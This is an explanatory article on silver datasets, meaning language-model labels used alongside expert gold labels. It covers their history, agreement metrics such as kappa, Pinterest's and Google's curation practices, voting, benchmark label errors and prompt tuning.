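# Silver datasets: language-model labels alongside human gold labels in high-stakes classification

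## What gold and silver labels are

A silver dataset is a set of items labelled by a machine, today usually a large language model, without a person checking each label. Teams use it alongside a smaller golden dataset, labelled by trained people, when they have more material to sort than their experts can read, such as posts on a social platform, clinical notes or legal questions.

A label is the category that a person or program assigns to an item, such as "breaks the policy" or "does not break the policy". Classification is the task of assigning labels from a fixed list, and a classifier is a program that does this. A small classifier is a cheap, fast model that a team has trained for one labelling task. A large language model is a general-purpose model that can take on a new labelling task from written instructions (the prompt), but it costs more per item. A labeller can be either kind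 of model or a person, whether an expert or an ordinary reviewer.

A gold label is assigned or adjudicated by trained people using a written definition, and serves as the reference for judging other labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists at the image-sharing platform curate a golden set of moderation decisions, which the company uses to score both its human moderators and its language models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns against putting gold items into prompts or training data, because a model that has already seen the answers will look more accurate than it is.

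A silver label is one that a machine produces and that people use without checking it individually. The term describes how the label was made, and an individual silver label may well be right. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting descriptions of datasets from research papers, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in 30 fields for each of 602 papers. Human annotators then reviewed the records of 102 papers, which became the gold part. The other 500 records kept the model's output unchanged and became the silver part. Both parts came from the same model and prompt, and they differ only in whether humans reviewed them. In the review, 16.6% of the annotators' ratings marked the model's entry as partly or wholly wrong, and nobody has looked for the corresponding errors in the silver records.

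A classification is high-stakes when its errors do serious harm, when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, or when errors are hard to undo. Detecting depression from someone's posts can meet all of these conditions. A miss may leave a person without help, and a false alarm may attach a psychiatric label to someone who is well. For this task, *Still Not Quite There!* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label 22,124 posts because reading such long, complex texts by hand would have cost too much. It kept the 7,667 posts that the model linked to depression or anxiety as a silver corpus for training, separate from the benchmark for testing. The stakes depend as much on how a label is used as on its subject. A wrong label among thousands of training examples does less harm than the same label in a decision about one person.

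### Three uses of a silver set

Researchers can use silver labels to train another model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) studied which language models scientists use in their research, across 21 million articles. A keyword search could not distinguish papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Dunivin checked the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash against 150 hand-labelled passages, had it label 1,500 passages, and trained a small classifier on those silver labels to process the whole corpus. Errors in the silver labels matter to the extent that the classifier learns them.

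Silver labels can also be used to estimate a rate, usually prevalence, which is the share of items that truly belong to the class of interest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, in which a language model labels a sample of content every day. Individual mistakes don't distort the estimate if misses and false alarms cancel out. They usually don't cancel out when violations are rare, because harmless items vastly outnumber violating ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than misses. Pinterest's team therefore tunes the prompt mainly to reduce false alarms, while requiring the model to find a minimum share of violations.

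Finally, a silver label can decide an individual case, such as whether a platform removes a post or a clinic calls a patient. Errors then no longer average out, because each one affects a particular person. An organisation can use a language model heavily without letting it decide individual cases. In Meta's system for governing its internal data, a language model interprets new or ambiguous data assets, and engineers distil the results into fixed rules that people review. Those rules usually determine the production decision.

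### From voting programs to language models

The phrase "gold standard" predates gold and silver labels. *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle* gives two equally plausible origins: valuing currencies against gold, and the everyday use of "gold" for the best of its kind. In medicine, the phrase came to mean the most trustworthy test for a condition. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* explains that such a test is typically too slow or expensive for mass screening, so it is used to establish diagnoses and to judge the cheaper tests that most people get. Gold labels have the same role in relation to silver labels.

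At first, "silver" could describe labels from people as well as from machines. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) used gold, silver and bronze for three classes of human judge who rated search results. Gold judges were task experts who had written the search topics, silver judges were task experts who had not written them, and bronze judges were neither topic writers nor task experts.

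The machine sense comes from biomedical text mining. Researchers there tested their programs on collections of text that experts had annotated by hand. Annotation took so much time and money that these collections rarely exceeded a few thousand documents. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhman, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010) proposed an approximation that they called a silver standard corpus. CALBC, the Collaborative Annotation of a Large Biomedical Corpus, was a project of four European groups, each with its own program for finding the names of things such as genes and diseases. The groups would run all the programs over the same text and keep the annotations on which the programs agreed.

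The groups processed 150,000 abstracts from Medline, a database of biomedical literature. An annotation entered the silver corpus if at least two of the four programs agreed on it. Programs often mark slightly different stretches of text, such as "lung cancer" and "rare lung cancer", so the groups computed the similarity of each pair of annotations, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and counted 0.98 or above as a match. The organisers then ran an open challenge, with 50,000 abstracts for training and 100,000 for testing. The test set contained 1,121,705 silver annotations of chemicals, genes and proteins, diseases, and species.

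In *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2011) reported that the two best entries came from programs trained on the silver corpus itself, which reproduced its annotations with an average F-measure of about 85%. (The F-measure, or F1, is a single score that falls when a program misses annotations or adds spurious ones; 100% means a perfect match.) This is evidence that the annotations were consistent, but they could still be wrong, because a program can learn the voters' shared mistakes. The organisers also built a second version of the corpus, with the entrants' programs among the voters and a threshold of three votes. The two versions matched at 92% for species but only 50% for chemicals, so the chemical annotations depended heavily on which programs voted. Without gold annotations for the same text,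 nobody could tell which version was more accurate, and *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* later described the quality of the CALBC corpus as unclear for that reason.

Three members of the CALBC team later compared silver labels with gold directly. In *Training text chunkers on a silver standard corpus*, Kang, van Mulligen and Kors (2012) chose an easier task, splitting sentences into noun phrases and verb phrases, for which two hand-annotated collections of abstracts existed. They simulated a team that had gold labels in one biomedical subfield and needed a program for another. They trained three programs on 500 gold abstracts from the first collection, used these and two untrainable programs to annotate the second, and kept each noun phrase on which at least three of the five agreed. They then retrained the three programs on these silver labels and tested them on the second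 collection's gold annotations. OpenNLP, one of the three, reached an F-measure on noun phrases of 80.8% with gold labels from the first subfield, 83.9% with silver labels from the second, and 84.7% with gold labels from the second. Across the three programs, silver scored 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points below same-subfield gold for noun phrases and up to 1.7 points below for verb phrases.

In a second experiment, Kang, van Mulligen and Kors added silver labels to a very small gold set. Programs trained on ten gold abstracts and 490 silver ones did about as well as programs trained on 100 to 250 gold abstracts alone. This saves a lot of expert time, but the researchers still needed gold labels to train the voting programs and to test whether the method worked. The result did not carry over to every task. Chowdhury and Lavelli had found in 2011 that a gene-recognition program trained on CALBC's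 silver corpus did considerably worse than one trained on gold, and that adding silver to gold also lowered performance. Kang and colleagues suggested that the silver and gold texts in that study came from more distant domains than their own, and that recognising gene names is harder than finding phrases, so the silver labels may have been too poor.

Voting cannot make up for inaccurate tools. *Generation of Silver Standard Concept Annotations from Biomedical Texts* (Oellrich, Collier and colleagues, 2015) applied CALBC's two-of-four voting rule to disease-related terms in clinical records, and its best silver set reached an F-measure of 33% against gold. One of the four tools, the NCBO Annotator, scored 64% against the silver set it had helped create and 7% against the gold set.

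By 2023 researchers were using "silver" for labels from a single language model. *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) called GPT-4's labels silver and human labels gold, and found that the silver labels were a poor way to measure other models' performance. An English text-extraction model that scored 0.71 against the human labels scored 0.39 against GPT-4's. Models have become much better since then, and the practice has spread. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) had GPT-5.6 label 2,122 conversations between people and a chatbot by whether the user was seeking legal guidance, and asked human reviewers to check 200 of them as the gold set.

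Replacing a vote among programs with one language model's labels removed a safeguard. When four programs vote, their disagreements show which items are doubtful. A single model gives only one answer, and its errors tend to lean the same way throughout. Some teams now take a vote among several language models. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), small classifiers trained on a single model's labels inherited its bias, towards over-flagging in one case and under-flagging in another. A classifier trained on the majority vote of three models did better than either.

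Usage still varies, so readers have to check who or what assigned the labels in each paper. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), a study of signs of Alzheimer's disease in patient records, uses three tiers of about 16,000 sentences each. Its gold sentences come from real notes that two medical professionals annotated. Its silver sentences also come from real notes, but the language model Llama 65B labelled them. GPT-4 both wrote and labelled the bronze sentences, so they don't describe real patients. Bronze data still helped more than silver. A system trained on gold alone classified 90% of test sentences correctly; adding silver raised this to 91%, and adding bronze raised it to 93%. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product data in online shops, defines the tiers differently. Its bronze labels come from dictionaries, rules of thumb or weak models, and its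 silver labels can include a consensus of annotators that no expert has fully verified. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Weak Supervision for Social Media data annotation* (2023) proposes "electrum", after the natural alloy, for mixtures of gold and silver data.

### An invented example and its measures

Suppose, as an invented example with simple numbers, that a platform holds 1,000,000 items. The 10,000 most viewed items form its high-traffic tier and receive 80% of all views. A certain policy is broken by 0.5% of the items in that tier and 2% of the other 990,000. A language model labels the whole high-traffic tier, and experts also label a random 1,000 of those items.

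The invented platform has 19,850 violating items, a prevalence of just under 2%. These items make up a smaller share of views, because most viewing happens in the cleaner tier. If violating items get as many views as others in the same tier, the exposure-weighted prevalence, which is the share of views that go to the class of interest, is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%.

Suppose the language model finds 90% of the violations in the high-traffic tier and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items. The 10,000 items then divide as follows.

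| | Breaks the policy | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Model does not flag it | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The labeller produces 45 true positives, 199 false positives, 5 false negatives and 9,751 true negatives. Recall is the share of true violations that it finds, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 45 of 244, or 18%. A moderator who removed everything the labeller flagged would take down more than four harmless items for each violation. Someone who used the flags to estimate the violation rate would report 2.44%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

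Precision and the false positive rate both concern false alarms and are easy to confuse, but precision is calculated over flagged items and the false positive rate over all harmless items. Even a 2% false positive rate produces about 200 false alarms among 9,950 harmless items. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.31 in the example. If the model also states a confidence for each label, its calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives labels with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct.

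The platform's staff would see the model's 244 flags and the experts' labels for 1,000 items, not this table. Only about five of those 1,000 items would be violations, so if the model missed one more or one fewer of them, its estimated recall would change by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is (45 + 9,751) / 10,000, or 98%. It says little here, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. *Beyond kappa* sets out the ingredients: the observed agreement *p*ₒ, and the agreement *p*ₑ to expect if both labellers kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but handed them out independently of each other. Then

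κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa can be calculated by treating the truth as one labeller and the model as the other. The truth is "violation" for 0.5% of items and the model's label is "violation" for 2.44%, so the agreement expected by chance is *p*ₑ = 0.005 × 0.0244 + 0.995 × 0.9756 = 0.9708. Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.9796, so kappa is 0.0088 / 0.0292, or 0.30. Because nearly all items are harmless, random labelling at these rates would give 97% agreement, and the model gains less than a third of the remaining 3 or so percentage points.

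Most of this effect comes from violations being rare. In the next table, only the frequency of violations changes. The invented model's recall stays at 90% and its false positive rate at 2%.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 18% | 0.30 |
| 2% | 98% | 48% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 94% | 98% | 0.88 |

The same thing happens with human labellers. The two reviewers who checked the legal conversations for Mohseni and Spanakis agreed 96.5% of the time on whether a user was seeking guidance, with a kappa of 0.93. They agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the model had picked the right legal topic, but kappa was only 0.56. The first question split the conversations fairly evenly, whereas 94% of all judgements on the second were "correct". Two people ticking "correct" at random that often would agree on 89% of cases.

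Some statisticians regard this behaviour as a defect. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through a case in which agreement is high and kappa is negative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that kappa treats raters as if they were always guessing, and so gives experts no credit for correctly recognising that most cases belong to the common class. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. This estimate becomes very small when one class is rare. The objection has force when both classes matter equally, but less when a platform is looking for rare violations. In the invented example, the language model finds 45 of the 50 violations and gets an AC1 of 0.98, but a program that never flags anything gets more than 0.99.

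## What makes a human label gold

The measures in the invented example compare a language model's labels with the truth. In practice, a team has only human labels to compare them with, and organisations disagree about whether to treat those human labels as the truth.

Tian and colleagues treat Pinterest's golden set as ground truth. A label is correct if it reflects the intent of the written policy, as judged by the company's specialists. Google's advertising-safety team, in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), assumes no ground truth, because deciding whether an advertisement is clickbait takes interpretation and even policy experts differ. Precision and recall need a true label, so the team instead uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well experts agree with one another. The team treats that figure as the ceiling for how well a model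 can agree with them.

Which position makes sense depends partly on what is being labelled. A company writes its own content policy, so it can appoint someone whose reading is final in doubtful cases. But whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what doctors agree on.

Agreement also proves less than it may seem to. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a limit on the average accuracy of *K* annotators from how often they agree, assuming that one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. If every pair agrees on a share *a* of the items, average accuracy is at most

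√((1 + (*K* − 1)*a*) / *K*).

Three annotators who all agree on 80% of items are at most 93% accurate on average. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because annotators who misread the policy in the same way can agree on every item and still be wrong about many of them. Pinterest therefore tracks agreement and correctness separately. Low kappa among reviewers suggests an unclear policy or poor training. High kappa with many errors against the golden set suggests that the reviewers have all learned the same mistake.

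### How Pinterest builds its golden set

Tian and colleagues rank labellers by how much Pinterest trusts them. Policy experts rank highest; they write the policy and have the final word on its meaning. Subject-matter experts come next, and they label and adjudicate the golden set. Below them are the leads, experienced reviewers who oversee the large workforce at the bottom of the ranking. Labels from the highest-ranked experts cost the most, so the golden set is small and Pinterest has to choose its items carefully.

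Software converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and assigns the image to one of 256 clusters. Semantic coverage is the share of these clusters with at least one item in the golden set. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a set could reach 100% and still contain no violating item from many clusters.

A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how the golden set and production traffic are distributed across the clusters. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, the divergence is ½*D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½*D*(*Q*‖*M*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no clusters.

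Pinterest finds new items for its golden set by training a model to predict, from an item's embedding, how likely the item is to be in the set already. Candidates come from sources such as user reports and the samples used to measure prevalence. Experts label the low-scoring candidates first because these are unlike anything they have labelled so far. Each release of the set is fixed and tied to a particular version of the policy.

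Pinterest deliberately includes more rare and borderline content in its golden set than appears in production, and its golden set for adult content has a good balance of violating and harmless items. A random sample, like the invented platform's 1,000 items with about five violations, would show little about how a labeller handles different kinds of violation.

The share of violations in the golden set can't be used to estimate their prevalence on the platform. Precision on the set can't be assumed to hold in production either, because it depends on how common violations are. The invented language model has a precision of 98% on a set that is half violations, but 18% in the high-traffic tier. Recall and the false positive rate will be similar in production only if the items there are about as difficult, and a set with many borderline cases will tend to understate a labeller's performance.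 The set is better suited to comparing labellers on identical items. Even then, if one labeller finds more violations and another raises fewer false alarms, the better choice depends on how common violations are in production.

### Google's expert-curation study

Krause and Chang wanted to find out how few expert labels a model needs if the experts label the most useful items. In their procedure, a language model receives a description of the content to look for, such as clickbait, and at most a few examples, then labels a large collection of advertisements. Software clusters the advertisements labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately, then looks for overlaps between the two sets of clusters, where the model has given similar advertisements different labels. It sends the closest pairs with opposite labels to experts. If there are too many pairs, those that cover more of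 the collection go first.

The team randomly splits the expert labels into one set for testing the model and another for fine-tuning it (training it further). The fine-tuned model then labels the advertisements again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

The study tried this on an easier and a harder task, using two small Gemini models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels, about 95% of them "benign". Training on expert labels used 400 to 450 labels for the easier task and about 250 for the harder one. Around 40% of the curated items were positive. The table gives the kappas.

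| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |

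The larger model did clearly better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did about equally well with either, so using expert labels still saved a great deal of labelling. No model agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from expertise, because the expert labels also covered harder items and a far more even mix of classes. The study didn't train any models on crowd labels for the curated items. The test items came from the same selection procedure as the expert training items, which may have favoured the models trained on them. The crowd's kappas come from these items too, and crowd workers may do better on ordinary advertisements.

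Krause and Chang report that in their work expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement among the experts (kappa) was above 0.8. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since expert labels still showed a gain on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78.

### What a majority vote adds

Teams that can't get enough specialist time often ask several ordinary reviewers and take the majority label. The case for this goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority is more likely to be right than an individual if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Suppose three independent reviewers are each 90% accurate. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2%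 of the time, 7.2 percentage points more than a single reviewer.

Pinterest measured a smaller gain on its adult-content golden set, where the majority vote of three non-expert reviewers was 3.6 points more accurate than one reviewer. Tian and colleagues publish only differences from the single reviewer, but together those differences are consistent with a single reviewer being right about 80% of the time. If three such reviewers made independent errors, a majority vote would gain about nine points.

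Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, even when the reviewers never speak to each other. The *Jury Theorems* entry explains that shared evidence and concepts push voters towards the same answer, right or wrong. Moderators, for example, read the same ambiguous sentence in the policy, go through the same training and see the same cropped image.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three 90% accurate reviewers makes half of their errors on items that mislead all three. These items make up 5% of the total, and the majority gets every one of them wrong. On the rest, the reviewers err independently and the vote removes most of their mistakes. The majority is then 94.2% accurate, and adding more reviewers like these could not raise it above 95%.

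*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a formula to express this loss as a number of effective votes. If the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent voters. In the invented case ρ is 0.47, so three reviewers are worth about one and a half independent ones. The paper estimates that panels of people have roughly twice as many effective votes as panels of language models. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it doesn't capture habits that a particular person brings to every item.

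Discussion can find cases that a vote misses. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Measured against that consensus, individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote found 88.1%, and discussion found the remaining 11.9%. Some disagreements came from dust spots and lens artefacts that looked like disease, and others came from vague boundaries between grades, which the specialists made more precise as they went.

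The researchers also gave their software sharper images. Its measured ability to detect mild or worse disease improved clearly when judged against the consensus, but hardly at all against the majority vote. The consensus could still be wrong, since any sign of disease that all three specialists overlooked would be missing from it.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Machine-learning researchers long treated the labels in public test sets as correct. They used these labels as gold, although many came from crowd workers or partly automatic collection and would not meet a strict definition of the term. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the largest sets, where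 they reviewed only a sample of the flagged items. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

Error rates averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. In ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, the reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or nearly 6%. Only 1,428 of these had a clear replacement label. For the rest, the reviewers found several valid labels, found none, or could not agree.

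Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so a team using a test set with more errors could choose the worse model.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers still use ImageNet's original labels. For the paper, seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images. Models gave them suggestions, which may have influenced some of their choices. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the 2021 figure. The earlier figure was a lower bound because people had checked only the flagged images. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any class.

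The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them as new cases came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. An instruction to label every visible object also failed, because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

With the new labels, the measured accuracy of general-purpose multimodal models rose by 5 to 6 points, while models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. The new scoring helps every model because it accepts any valid label, but the original labels had favoured models that had learned ImageNet's conventions.

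Answers written by experts can still be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Another team had already revised the exam systematically in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

Such errors do the most damage when the class of interest is rare. Suppose the invented platform's experts recognise every violation but wrongly label 1% of harmless items as violations. Their 1,000 items include about five violations, but they would report about 15. A language model that finds 90% of the real violations would appear to find only 31%, because about ten of the reported violations are harmless items, and the model would correctly pass nearly all of them.

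One remedy is to recheck gold labels that a capable model contradicts. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to do this and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Rechecking can't reveal errors that the model shares with the experts, and it doesn't always settle which label is right. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of unhelpful patterns of thought, three experts compared gold labels with GPT-4's on 101 items where the two differed, without knowing which was which. Each expert's choices split almost evenly between the two. Agreement between the experts was low, with kappas of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11.

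### Disagreement that one label erases

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the reasons annotators disagree into flaws in the task (such as unclear guidelines or careless work), ambiguity in the item, and differences in their perspectives. A team can fix unclear guidelines by rewriting them, but it can't remove a difference in perspective that way without choosing a side.

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, using a shared rubric. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a statistic for which 0.40 is usually considered the minimum acceptable value. It was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm.

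Some raters consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural context. An average of their scores would represent none of these views. The study had only three raters, who judged isolated replies on a graded scale. Psychiatrists might agree more on a narrower yes-or-no question.

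Overall agreement can also hide where annotators disagree. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the group chosen as safe, but disagreed on 120 near-violations and 163 posts from the moderated group. A third annotator settled these cases, and the resulting labels look the same as the undisputed ones.

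*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting discriminates, because it discards the judgement of minorities in tasks such as recognising abuse, where they may notice harm that others miss. A platform still has to keep a post or remove it, and a clear policy can legitimately overrule a reviewer's personal view. But the team can keep the individual labels and use them to tell whether a model that contradicts the majority has made an error or sided with a sizeable minority of experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) recommends comparing the model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, much like Google's comparison.

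### Relabelling after a policy change

A gold label can also become wrong when the policy changes. When Pinterest revises a policy, its subject-matter experts relabel the existing golden set under the new text. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items' labels have changed, before the company changes any reviewer's instructions or any model's prompt. Pinterest then tests all its labellers against only the new labels.

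Revising the labeling rules can change many labels. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts by how strongly each post set men and women against each other. A policy revision based on exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

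Lu and colleagues propose a system that labels each post by a vote among similar past cases. After the team updated the labels of those cases to match a new policy, the system lost less than two points on either measure. This approach avoids retraining the model, but someone still has to decide how the new policy applies to the old cases.

This work is feasible for a small golden set. For large training sets, relabelling old data is often impractical, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio-streaming company Spotify. People can also easily misjudge even well-labelled images when a small clause in the policy changes the right answer, as human checks showed for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark that varies the policy attached to an image.

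## How a language model produces silver labels and how good they are

A language model that labels items for a platform works from a written policy, as the experts who make gold labels do. A team puts the policy and an item into a prompt, the model answers, and software stores the answer as a silver label. The team's choices at each step affect the result, so a test score measures the whole procedure, not just the model.

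### From policy to stored label

The policy may take up one sentence or several pages. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on Bluesky posts and gave them the network's one-sentence definition of rudeness. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that the policy alone takes up about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompts for Pinterest's daily measurements.

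Explicit labelling rules usually improve agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts themselves and gave 13 language models the same instructions. On one task with vague instructions, agreement among the students was only about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of labellers. They then added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Prompting techniques such as giving the model a role made little difference compared with clear rules.

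Researchers at Caltech found that models given a definition that was wrong for the task often applied it, and were about as confident as models given the right one. High stated confidence therefore doesn't show that the prompt describes the policy correctly.

The model then receives the item with its context. Pinterest's model receives the image or video frames, along with the title and other text. Chou and colleagues used only text posts and left out replies and posts with links or mentions. A production system has to label these too, and their meaning often depends on something outside the post.

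Pinterest's model returns a structured record with a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The reason helps reviewers spot when the model has misread a rule, but it doesn't prove that the model reached its label that way.

Software also needs rules for answers that don't fit the format. In the Bluesky study, some open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) reached a limit of 10,000 tokens without finishing their answers on some posts, and the researchers excluded those posts. Some companies' content filters blocked posts before the model could answer, and the researchers counted these as "yes". Excluding unanswered posts raises a model's score if those posts were harder than average, and counting blocked posts as violations adds a false alarm whenever the filter blocks a harmless one.

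### Repeated runs and votes

Some teams run the same prompt several times to see how much the labels vary. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs gave almost identical scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.994. Random variation was therefore not a major source of error, but a model that misreads the policy will make the same mistake in every run.

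Teams can instead combine labels from different models. Three models always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, but with more categories they may give three different answers. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for users of AI companions, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide such cases because it had disagreed with the majority least often. The model that agrees most with the others isn't necessarily the most accurate.

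A majority vote among models doesn't always match human labels better than the best single model does. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Against the human consensus, Gemini reached a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, while their majority vote reached 0.74. Voting would still have protected a team that didn't know in advance which model was best from relying on a weaker one.

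A more elaborate method gives better labellers more weight. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) uses an algorithm that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). The algorithm estimates the true labels from the votes, uses those labels to estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, and then uses these error rates to revise the labels. It repeats this until the results stop changing much, and gives every label a probability. If most of the models make the same error, though, the algorithm may count that error as evidence that they are reliable. Honnibal says the method can give mixed results without gold data, and recommends creating some.

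Honnibal tried this workflow on two small sets of texts, where the task was to find names, such as those of people or software tools. Three to five open-weight models, together with rules written by a coding assistant, matched OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on one set and beat it on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. A person then spent 10 to 20 minutes on the most uncertain cases, which left 50% to 60% fewer errors than in GPT 5.6 Sol's output. The rules may account for some of the gain, and Honnibal's company makes the software for this workflow.

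Disagreement among several models also helps flag texts that people may label differently, which a single model's label does not. If *p* is the share of models that answer "yes", Nakamura and colleagues measure disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the tasks where the students agreed most, this measure averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. Teams can send the texts on which the models disagree to people.

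### Tuning a prompt against gold labels

Engineers at Pinterest change a prompt, run it on the golden set and see whether the results improve. Tian and colleagues point out that this is much faster than retraining a worldwide workforce. A team can also set a target score for a prompt in advance. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the prompt must score 5% higher than a non-expert reviewer on informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate.

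Tuning makes the winning prompt look better than it is. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, each of which would label 90% of all items correctly, and tests them on the same 200 gold items. By chance, some will score above 90% and others below. If their errors are independent, the best will score nearly 94% on average, even though it is no better than the rest. Real prompts for the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. But engineers also write rules to correct the model's mistakes on particular gold items, and these rules may not help with other items.

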